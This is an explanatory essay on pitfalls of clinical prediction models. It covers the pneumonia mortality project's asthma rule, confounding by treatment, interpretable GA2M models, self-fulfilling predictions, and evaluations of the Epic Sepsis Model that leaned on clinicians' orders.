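*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia. The patients had left 78 US hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 variables to describe each patient, including age, asthma, breathing rate and X-ray findings. The team fitted the models to 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died in hospital.

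The team designed the test around the decision to send patients home. They sorted the test patients by predicted risk and counted the deaths among the lowest-risk 10%, 20%, and so on up to 60%. Fewer than 1.5% of the lowest-risk 30% had died, whichever model the team used. At every cutoff, the death rates for the eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

One of the eight methods learned rules, such as one that classifies a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 as low-risk (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). Nearly nine in ten patients survive, so a program that only maximizes the number of correct answers can do well by classifying almost everyone as low-risk, which makes it no use here. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, the rules classified 98.9% of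 test patients as low-risk, and almost 10% of those patients had died.

Ambrosino and his co-authors therefore raised the penalty for labeling a patient who died as low-risk. When they set it at 30 times the penalty for the opposite error, the rules labeled 1,521 test patients low-risk, of whom 15 had died, or about 1%, the rate the project's clinicians considered acceptable. These rules were more useful even though the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 45%.

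The models were meant to help decide which patients could stay at home, but every patient in these records had been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out that their rules had therefore learned to predict a low risk of death *in hospital*. Cooper and colleagues said they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They called this assumption pragmatic and said that the models would eventually have to be tested as aids to real decisions. The assumption could fail badly for patients with asthma.

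### The asthma rule and the decision against the network

Neither of these papers includes the asthma rule. The story comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the original project. According to that paper, the rule-learning system produced the rule "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)" on one of the project's datasets. Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

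The neural network combined its inputs through about 600 adjustable weights, and nobody could tell from them what rules it had learned. The team inferred that the network must have learned the asthma pattern because the rule learner had. They could have checked this by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the predicted risks, but the 2015 paper reports no such check. The inference is probably right, because asthma was among the network's inputs and the project's logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight.

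The team could have repaired the network for asthma by refitting it without the asthma patients, dropping asthma from the inputs, or labeling every asthma patient in the fitting data as a death. They rejected the network because it might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and his co-authors give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, the network might rate them as low-risk and recommend sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead, where anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

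They seem to have given up a lot of accuracy. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a second set of 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom had been treated at home. The models predicted a "dire outcome", meaning death, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure.

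The gap of 0.09 overstates how much worse a readable model has to perform. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when fitted to 1,200 cases but 0.774 when fitted to 1,601, perhaps because of how the team selected its variables. A set of 35 rules scored 0.851 on the same test patients, and the network's lead over it was not statistically significant. On the larger dataset of 14,199 patients, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02. None of the 35 rules involves asthma, which suggests that the famous asthma rule came from the larger, inpatient-only dataset.

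### How a correct prediction leads to a harmful decision

Suppose pneumonia patients with asthma die at a rate of 5% with intensive care and 20% without it, and other patients die at a rate of 11%. Doctors send every asthma patient to intensive care, so a model fitted to the patients' records correctly predicts a 5% risk for those with asthma. A hospital then decides to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%. The asthma patients go home without intensive care, and 20% of them die.

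This is confounding by treatment. Asthma was associated with survival in the records because doctors chose the treatment partly based on whether a patient had asthma. In one sense the rule was right about the cause, since asthma did make these patients safer by getting them better care. But the rule had a hidden dependency on doctors continuing to provide that care.

Some notation separates the two kinds of risk. Let $Y=1$ mean that the patient dies, let $T$ be the treatment the patient received, and let $Y_t$ be the outcome the patient would have under treatment $t$. Write $\pi_0(t\mid x)$ for how often doctors gave treatment $t$ to patients with recorded facts $x$. The risk under usual care is

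$$p(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_t p(Y_t=1\mid x,\,T=t)\;\pi_0(t\mid x).$$

The relevant risk when deciding whether to send a patient home is $p(Y_{\text{home}}=1\mid x)$, the probability that a patient with features $x$ would die if sent home. In the example, an asthma patient's risk of death is 5% under the existing care policy $\pi_0$ but 20% if sent home. Changing $\pi_0$ also changes the relation between $x$ and death.

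A held-out test cannot reveal the problem, because the held-out patients also received usual care. Suppose one model gives asthma patients a risk of 5% and another gives them 20%, and a test scores them by the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. For any prediction $q$, the average score on asthma patients is

$$E[(q-Y)^2]=(q-0.05)^2+0.0475.$$

The model that predicts 5% scores 0.0475 and the one that predicts 20% scores 0.07, where lower is better. If 100 of 1,000 test patients have asthma and the models use no other information, the first model also has the better AUC, at 0.53 compared with 0.47. Yet the second model's prediction is the correct one for asthma patients who don't receive intensive care. An external test would fail in the same way wherever doctors send asthma patients to intensive care, and the Pittsburgh records already came from 78 hospitals.

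In the real project, the clinicians wanted a death rate near 1% among patients sent home, so the people at risk would have been asthma patients whose pneumonia looked mild. In the invented example, asthma multiplies the odds of death by 0.43 under usual care and by 2.0 without intensive care. If the same multipliers hold for milder cases, accounting for asthma would lower a patient's predicted risk from 2% to 0.9%, and the patient would qualify to go home. The actual risk at home would be about 4%.

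Whether the prediction is wrong depends on how people use it. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana describes the unedited model as correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers. An insurer that only wants to predict how many customers will die needs their risk under usual care, because it doesn't plan to change that care. But the model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

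### The readable model of 2015

Twenty years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients, with the same division into fitting and test cases. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, its formula is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Ordinary logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight. A GA2M replaces each weight with a curve $f_j$ that can take almost any shape, and adds a few terms $f_{ij}$ that each depend on two inputs. A person can view each curve as a graph and each two-input term as a colored map. To get a patient's predicted risk, one reads a score off each graph and map, adds up the scores and converts the sum to a probability.

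The fitting procedure builds the one-input curves from many small decision trees. It then looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error. Based on cross-validation, the team kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Together with the 46 one-input curves, that gave the model 56 terms.

Scores are in log odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50 and reaches about +0.35 at 86. All else equal, an 86-year-old therefore has about 1.9 times the odds of death of a 50-year-old.

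The GA2M had an AUC of 0.857 on the test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted decision trees. Its lead over logistic regression came largely from how the two methods handled numbers such as age. The logistic regression used ranges that doctors had drawn up in the 1990s, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana's team gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC dropped by about 0.01.

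The asthma graph has only two values, and the one for patients with asthma lowers the predicted risk, which is the same pattern the rule learner had found. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and his co-authors suspected that these patients, too, got care earlier or got more of it. Nobody in the original project had recognized these two patterns, even though it also had readable models, perhaps partly because its rule sets for the larger dataset contained 204 rules on average.

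Interpreting some of the graphs requires knowledge that isn't in the model. The 2015 paper's "history of chest pain" is listed among the 1997 variables as *pleuritic* chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. The database also recorded a finding as zero whether it was normal or missing from the notes, so patients too confused to report pain would look the same as patients who had none. Because confusion is a sign of severe illness, this could make chest pain look protective even if patients with it were treated no differently.

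The heart-rate graph was strange for the same reason. It showed no difference in risk between rates of 40 and 120, but the team found no recorded heart rates in that range, and the value for 91% of patients was zero.

The curves also showed sudden jumps in risk at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and his co-authors wondered whether retirement and a change of insurance explained the first jump. They wondered whether the second arose because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but thought it might also be an accident of how the model fit the data. Caruana now warns that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human decisions or policies.

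A rule of thumb can produce such a jump. Suppose that patients whose result on a blood test is near 100 have about a 12% risk of death without treatment, and that doctors give everyone above 100 a drug that cuts the risk by a third. The records will show a 12% risk just below 100 and 8% just above it. Someone who attributes the drop to the patients' biology rather than the drug will conclude that a result of 101 is safer than 99, and may stop giving the drug to the patients it was protecting. A jump like this is a useful warning, but a method that forces every curve to be smooth may hide it. Caruana and his co-authors found that smooth curves missed some of the detail in their graphs and predicted less accurately.

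Even a GA2M can become too large to read in full. The same paper's second model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. The team explained it by showing, for each of three patients, the six terms that added most to the predicted risk. Such a list would not have shown the asthma problem, because the asthma term *lowers* the predicted risk. Measuring how often people notice a fault in a readable model requires experiments.

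### Whether intensive care was the reason

The explanation for the asthma pattern is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues give no data or citation for it. They don't say how many asthma patients went to intensive care, or how their death rate compared with that of asthma patients on ordinary wards. The 46 inputs cover the patients' condition and history but not their treatment, so nobody could check the explanation from the inputs alone.

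Later studies of other lung infections give it some support. *Outcomes and risk factors with COVID-19 or influenza in hospitalized asthma patients* found that patients with asthma went to intensive care more often than other patients and died less often. But only 21% to 23% of the asthma patients with influenza and 31% of those with COVID-19 went to intensive care. These figures are far below what "usually" implies, though they come from different diseases and a later period.

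Asthma patients may also get different treatment outside intensive care. In *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*, a study of US patients in 2009, 61% of those with asthma received steroids by mouth or injection, compared with 29% of those without. The two groups received antiviral drugs about equally often. If the pneumonia patients' treatment differed in a similar way, that difference might explain more of the pattern than intensive care does.

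*Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* discusses other possible explanations for asthma patients' better outcomes, in the case of influenza. Doctors might admit asthma patients with milder illness, which would make them look healthier than other patients in the hospital. The paper cites a clinical study by Myles and colleagues that found evidence against this. Patients with and without asthma were equally likely to have pneumonia on admission, and those with asthma were more likely to have severe breathing trouble. Myles and colleagues thought that steroids taken before admission contributed to the better outcomes. The paper's own finding, on coinfection with influenza and *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia, suggests that allergic airway disease may itself protect against some lethal infections.

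These explanations have different consequences for a patient sent home. The patient would lose the benefit of intensive care, but one who already took steroids for asthma could keep taking them, and any biological protection would remain. All of these explanations fit the same pattern in the hospital records, so the records don't show how much danger asthma patients would have faced at home.

### What editing a term does

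A GA2M is easy to edit. Its builders shift each graph so that its average score across the training data is zero, so they can delete one without biasing the predictions overall. They can also redraw a graph by hand. For asthma, Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

Deleting the asthma term gives the right answer only if asthma makes no difference to the risk under the new policy. In the invented example, the fitted asthma score is −0.85 compared with other patients, and deletion changes it to 0, but the correct score without intensive care is +0.70. The model would then predict a risk of about 11% for asthma patients whose real risk at home is 20%.

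This error can matter even with the project's cautious threshold of 1%. Deleting the asthma term would keep the earlier patient in hospital, because that patient's risk was 2% without it. But a patient whose risk was 0.8% without the term would still be sent home, where the real risk would be 1.6%. An editor has to know the +0.70 to draw the graph correctly, and that number isn't in the records. Changing the sign of a term on medical advice may be much safer than leaving it alone, but the size of the new effect is a guess unless it comes from other evidence.

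The model's terms also overlap. One of the 46 inputs is the number of diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten diseases counted, according to the 1997 list. A patient whose only other illness is asthma gets one score for asthma and another, which raises the predicted risk, for having one disease instead of none. If asthma is milder than the other nine diseases, the fitted asthma score has to be negative to correct for this, even if treatment had no effect. Anyone who edits the asthma graph should first add the two scores together. The same applies to chronic lung disease, which is also in the count.

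Caruana recommends keeping suspect inputs such as asthma during fitting and editing their terms afterwards, rather than leaving them out from the start. Suppose that half the patients who wheeze have asthma, and that the death rate is 5% with asthma and 11% without. Wheezing patients then die at a rate of 8%. A model without asthma as an input will treat wheezing as protective, and there will be no asthma graph in which to spot the problem. If the model has both inputs, the asthma graph can absorb the effect, which makes it easier to see and remove.

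### Predicting risk under a chosen treatment

A more direct approach is to estimate $p(Y_t=1\mid x)$, the risk under a particular treatment. The standard method compares patients who were alike before treatment. Let $z$ be the facts that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, such as the severity of the illness. Then

$$p(Y_t=1\mid x)=\sum_z p(Y=1\mid x,z,T=t)\,p(z\mid x).$$

Suppose that 1,000 asthma patients divide equally into severe and mild cases, and that doctors now send only some of them to intensive care:

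| | Patients in intensive care | Deaths | Patients elsewhere | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 400 | 32 (8%) | 100 | 32 (32%) |
| Mild cases | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 32 (8%) |
| All | 500 | 34 (6.8%) | 500 | 64 (12.8%) |

A simple comparison puts the risk without intensive care at 12.8%, which is too low because most of the patients who went without it were mild cases. The formula weights severe and mild cases by their shares of all asthma patients, which gives a risk of $0.5\times32\%+0.5\times8\%=20\%$. The same calculation for intensive care gives 5%.

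The method requires records that include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and no test on the same records can confirm that they do. Doctors must also have given each treatment to some patients of every kind. If every severe case had gone to intensive care, the 32% in the table would be missing. Nobody in the records used by Cooper and colleagues had stayed at home, so the method couldn't estimate any patient's risk at home.

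The 1997 paper acknowledged this. It discussed randomly assigning patients to home or hospital care, but rejected the experiment as unethical because some severely ill people would be treated at home. It instead described a plan to use the second dataset, which included patients treated at home, to build models that predicted outcomes separately for home and hospital care.

The 2005 paper also used that dataset, but its best network learned to predict the place of treatment instead of taking it as an input. This was one of several extra outcomes that the network predicted alongside the main one to improve accuracy. Cooper and colleagues estimated that hospitals following the network would have treated 394 of the 686 test patients at home, compared with the 280 whom doctors actually treated there. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. Across US emergency departments, the reduction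 in admissions would have saved about $1.48 billion a year in 1994 dollars.

But doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows how these patients would have done at home. Its estimate of safety assumes that their outcomes would have been the same, an assumption the asthma rule had called into question. If staying at home had caused a dire outcome in just 5% of the 132, there would have been about seven more such outcomes. The rate among the 394 would then have been 3.0% instead of 1.3%, compared with 1.8% among the patients whom doctors had treated at home.

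### Predictions that come true because of the harm

If a hospital had used the asthma rule, its staff might have noticed the harm by continuing to measure the model's accuracy. In the first invented example, the model's AUC is 0.53 under usual care. It falls to 0.46 when asthma patients are sent home and 20% of them die, because the model still ranks them as the safest. Staff would see this drop only after the extra deaths had occurred, 15 for every 100 asthma patients.

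Other models cause harm without any such warning. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumors have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though it would have helped them because fast-growing tumors respond better to it.

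In an invented example, suppose that when everyone got radiotherapy, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumors survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow-growing group still survive, but only 20 of the fast-growing group do. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the harm has widened the survival gap between the two groups. The hospital could take this as evidence that the model works well.

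van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both, in a simple setting with one yes-or-no input and a treatment that everyone or no one received in the past. They then list eight combinations of the old policy, the new policy and the direction in which the AUC moves. The model does harm in four of them, and the AUC rises in two of those four. A change in the AUC therefore shows nothing about harm unless one also knows how doctors treated patients before and whom they treat now.

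Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survive. But a model that led doctors to save lives would also become miscalibrated. In the setting that van Amsterdam and his co-authors study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after people start using it has not changed anyone's outcomes, so it was no use for deciding on treatment.

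Testing whether a model helps patients requires comparing their outcomes with and without it. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed randomly assigning doctors to work with or without a prediction model, leaving the final decision about each patient to the doctor. The 2005 paper cites a similar controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients. Giving doctors a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources, and the trial found no adverse effects on patients' well-being.

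## The Epic sepsis alert in hospitals outside its development data

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates which hospital patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals, and patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. Epic Systems released the model in 2018 as part of its electronic record software. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, whereas the pneumonia network was never used in patient care.

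Epic reported good accuracy for its sepsis model, but researchers at the University of Michigan later found that the model ranked patients no better than chance in the hours before doctors suspected sepsis. Most of its apparent accuracy came from scores calculated after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions.

### From patient record to alert

The model is a logistic regression fitted with a penalty that keeps its weights small. Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Its inputs include demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications (including antibiotics).

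*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model ran at Michigan's academic hospital. Every 20 minutes, the software calculated a score from 0 to 100 for each adult inpatient. A score of 6 or more set off an alert, a threshold that a hospital committee picked from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

Epic's own figures for the AUC ran from 0.76 to 0.83, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *A.I. Systems Diagnosing Sepsis*.

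### The Michigan evaluation and Epic's reply

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%), and the model's AUC was 0.63.

With the threshold at 6, the model generated alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, or about 12%. The model caught 33% of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis and missed the other 1,709.

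Wong, Otles and colleagues also counted the patients for whom an alert might have made a difference. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients who had an alert, with or without sepsis.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. According to Epic, their threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. Epic added that in real use the model would probably have found those 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed.

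A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases and would then miss more. Changing the threshold also doesn't change the AUC, and hospitals couldn't adjust the weights in this version. Epic's point about the 183 patients is fairer, although the study did not test whether doctors would have responded to those alerts.

Epic and the Michigan team also disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic identified cases by billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used surveillance criteria from the CDC, or diagnosis codes accompanied by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that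 its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

The definition of sepsis affects what a model learns. If the outcome is a doctor's decision to treat and bill for sepsis, signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis are excellent predictors. Tech Brew (2021) quotes Singh as saying of the model, "It's essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing".

### Doctors' orders as inputs

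Doctors' treatment changed who died in the pneumonia records, which confounded the link between asthma and survival. Treatment decisions were also among the sepsis model's inputs.

In a typical case, a doctor might think a patient looks unwell and order antibiotics and a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Once the antibiotics are in the patient's record, the score rises at the next calculation, because patients on antibiotics have sepsis more often than others. An hour later, new laboratory results show organ dysfunction, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who counts every score before that moment will record a successful early prediction, even though the doctor learned nothing new from the alert.

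Kamran and colleagues studied 3,766 hospitalizations with sepsis. In 85% of them, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor oxygen supply to the tissues) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met them. A federal quality measure encourages hospitals to treat sepsis early, which makes these early orders more likely.

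An extreme example shows how much accuracy the orders alone can supply. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order cultures for 40 of these 50, and for 95 of the other 950. A model whose only input is the culture order has an AUC of

$$0.8\times0.9+\tfrac12\,(0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9)=0.85.$$

The first term is the chance that a patient with sepsis has an order and a patient without sepsis has none. The second is half the chance of a tie. An AUC of 0.85 is higher than any Epic claimed, yet this model contains no information the doctors lacked. Before they place orders, every patient has the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

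### How the prediction window changes the AUC

The software produces dozens or hundreds of scores during one hospital stay, and evaluators need a single score per patient to calculate an ordinary AUC. They usually take the highest score before some cutoff. If $s_i(t)$ is patient $i$'s score at time $t$ and $\tau_i$ is the cutoff, then

$$S_i=\max_{t<\tau_i}s_i(t),\qquad \text{AUC}=P(S_i>S_j)+\tfrac12P(S_i=S_j),$$

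where $i$ is a random patient with sepsis and $j$ a random patient without it. The AUC therefore depends on $\tau$ as well as on the model. Here is an invented patient with sepsis:

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Patient arrives | 2 |
| 10:00 | Temperature and pulse rise | 3 |
| 10:30 | Doctor orders cultures and antibiotics | 3 |
| 10:45 | Score reflects the orders and sets off an alert | 7 |
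| 12:00 | Patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 9 |
| 18:00 | Patient is in intensive care | 18 |

Suppose the hospital has ten other patients, none with sepsis, whose highest scores are 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 8, 9 and 12. Over the whole stay, the patient with sepsis peaks at 18, which is higher than all ten, so the AUC is 1. Before the criteria are met, the patient's peak is 7, which is higher than seven of the ten, so the AUC is 0.7. Before the doctor's order, the peak is 3 and the AUC is 0.3. An evaluator who counts back from 12:00 would conclude that the alert gave 75 minutes' warning, although it came 15 minutes after the doctor had ordered treatment.

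Kamran and colleagues made this comparison on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of them.

| Scores used | AUC | Cases caught | Alerted patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

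In the last row, 5% of the alerted patients had sepsis, about the same share as if the hospital had chosen patients at random. Of the individual order types, blood cultures made the most difference. The AUC was 0.53 for scores before the culture order, compared with 0.61 for scores before the fluid order. Doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so Kamran's team took this as a sign that the model was reflecting clinicians' judgment.

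The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has other causes too. Early in a stay, the record contains less information about the patient. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when the first suspicious order was placed, and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To allow for this, the team built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so perhaps three fifths of Epic's drop would have happened without any orders among the inputs.

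The model may also have scored patients with sepsis over a shorter period than patients without it. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. Kamran and colleagues report order times only for patients with sepsis, so they probably included the other patients' scores until discharge. A patient with 86 hours of scores has many more chances to reach a high maximum than one with three hours, which could push the AUC below 0.5 even if the model ranked patients sensibly at any given moment. The AUC of 0.47 is good evidence that the alerts at Michigan rarely gave doctors useful early warning, but weaker evidence about how much of the model's accuracy came from the orders.

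Even an alert that comes several hours before a patient meets the criteria for sepsis could be later than a doctor's decision to treat. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers, who read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition that requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection.

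### Other hospitals and the arrival of COVID-19

The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), by Lyons and colleagues, covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, this may be because sepsis is hard to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. The team concluded that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, though those hospitals probably have fewer sepsis cases to find.

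Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the model caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median lead time of zero minutes. A study of five other hospitals, reported by TechTarget, found that Epic's model was less timely and missed more cases than SIRS and SOFA, two checklists that clinicians already used. The model had better overall accuracy than the checklists at higher thresholds.

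COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case in each health system, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients (35% fewer) and 1,363 alerts (43% more) a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

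Part of the rise in the share of patients who set off alerts came from hospitals canceling planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%, with no increase in the number of alerts. But the number of alerts rose by 410 a day, so the model must have been giving high scores to patients of a kind it had rarely scored before, or to more of the very ill. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

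Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, since many COVID-19 patients were in serious danger. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, even though the number of alerts differed greatly. A hospital that monitored only the AUC, which measures ranking, could therefore have missed the change.

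### The revised model and its rivals

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta et al., 2026) describes it as a combination of many decision trees, fitted to each hospital's records, that predicts sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes. Its inputs still include procedures and medications given.

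Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model at four health systems on 227,091 encounters between 2023 and 2025. The test was prospective because the data came from the months after each system began using its fitted model. The team also repeated Kamran's check, using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

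| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients above that threshold with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version was more accurate than the first at all four sites, where the first had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Its AUC fell by at most 0.03 when the team excluded scores from after the first order. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning time before that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. This is strong evidence that the new model depends much less on doctors' suspicions.

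Some features of the test may still make the model look more accurate than it is. The model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The alerts were also live during the test. An alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 criteria, so it can make the patient more likely to be counted as a case. The researchers found no increase in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. The data can't show how the model performs on patients whose sepsis every doctor missed, because patients who never got cultures and antibiotics don't count as cases.

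The measured accuracy of the new version also depends on the choice of window and unit. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle et al., 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 using one score per patient and 0.62 using every prediction separately, from the same data. The first figure describes how well the model separates patients over a whole stay. The second is closer to the problem of a nurse who sees a score and has to decide whether to act. At the four sites in the 2026 test, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Dutta and colleagues found, in 198,494 encounters, that measured accuracy also varied with the definition of sepsis.

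Other groups have reported higher AUCs for models such as COMPOSER, Sepsis Watch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). The studies used different patients, definitions and cutoffs, so these figures don't establish which model is best. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a TREWS study of more than 590,000 encounters in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. However, clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and the patients whose alerts they left unaddressed may have differed in other ways. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether Epic's new version saves lives.

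By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organizations still used the first.

### Whether the weights would have exposed the problem

The first version was a logistic regression, so anyone who had its weights could interpret it. Epic told Jercich that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but outside researchers had less information. A news report copied in the AI Incident Database quotes Wong, Otles and colleagues complaining that proprietary models came with confidential performance documents that no independent reviewer had checked.

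A list of inputs would have helped, because a doctor who saw antibiotics on it could have asked who orders them and when. But the weight on antibiotics does not show how much of the AUC depends on them. That also depends on how often doctors order antibiotics before the patient meets the sepsis criteria, which varies with each hospital's habits and isn't recorded in the model.

Removing every order from the inputs would not have been enough either. Kamran's team built a comparison model without orders, and its AUC before the first order was 0.51, so it would have been almost useless as an early warning. Someone reading its weights would have found them medically sensible and seen no sign of this problem. Laboratory results can also carry the same information as orders, because a lactate result exists only if somebody ordered the test.

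The timing of the test mattered more. Kamran and colleagues showed the problem without the model's weights, using only the scores, the order times and the times when patients met the criteria. Their data begin in October 2018, more than two years before Wong, Otles and colleagues published the first Michigan evaluation. Any hospital that ran the model had the same kinds of records.

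## Chest X-ray models that used signs of the hospital

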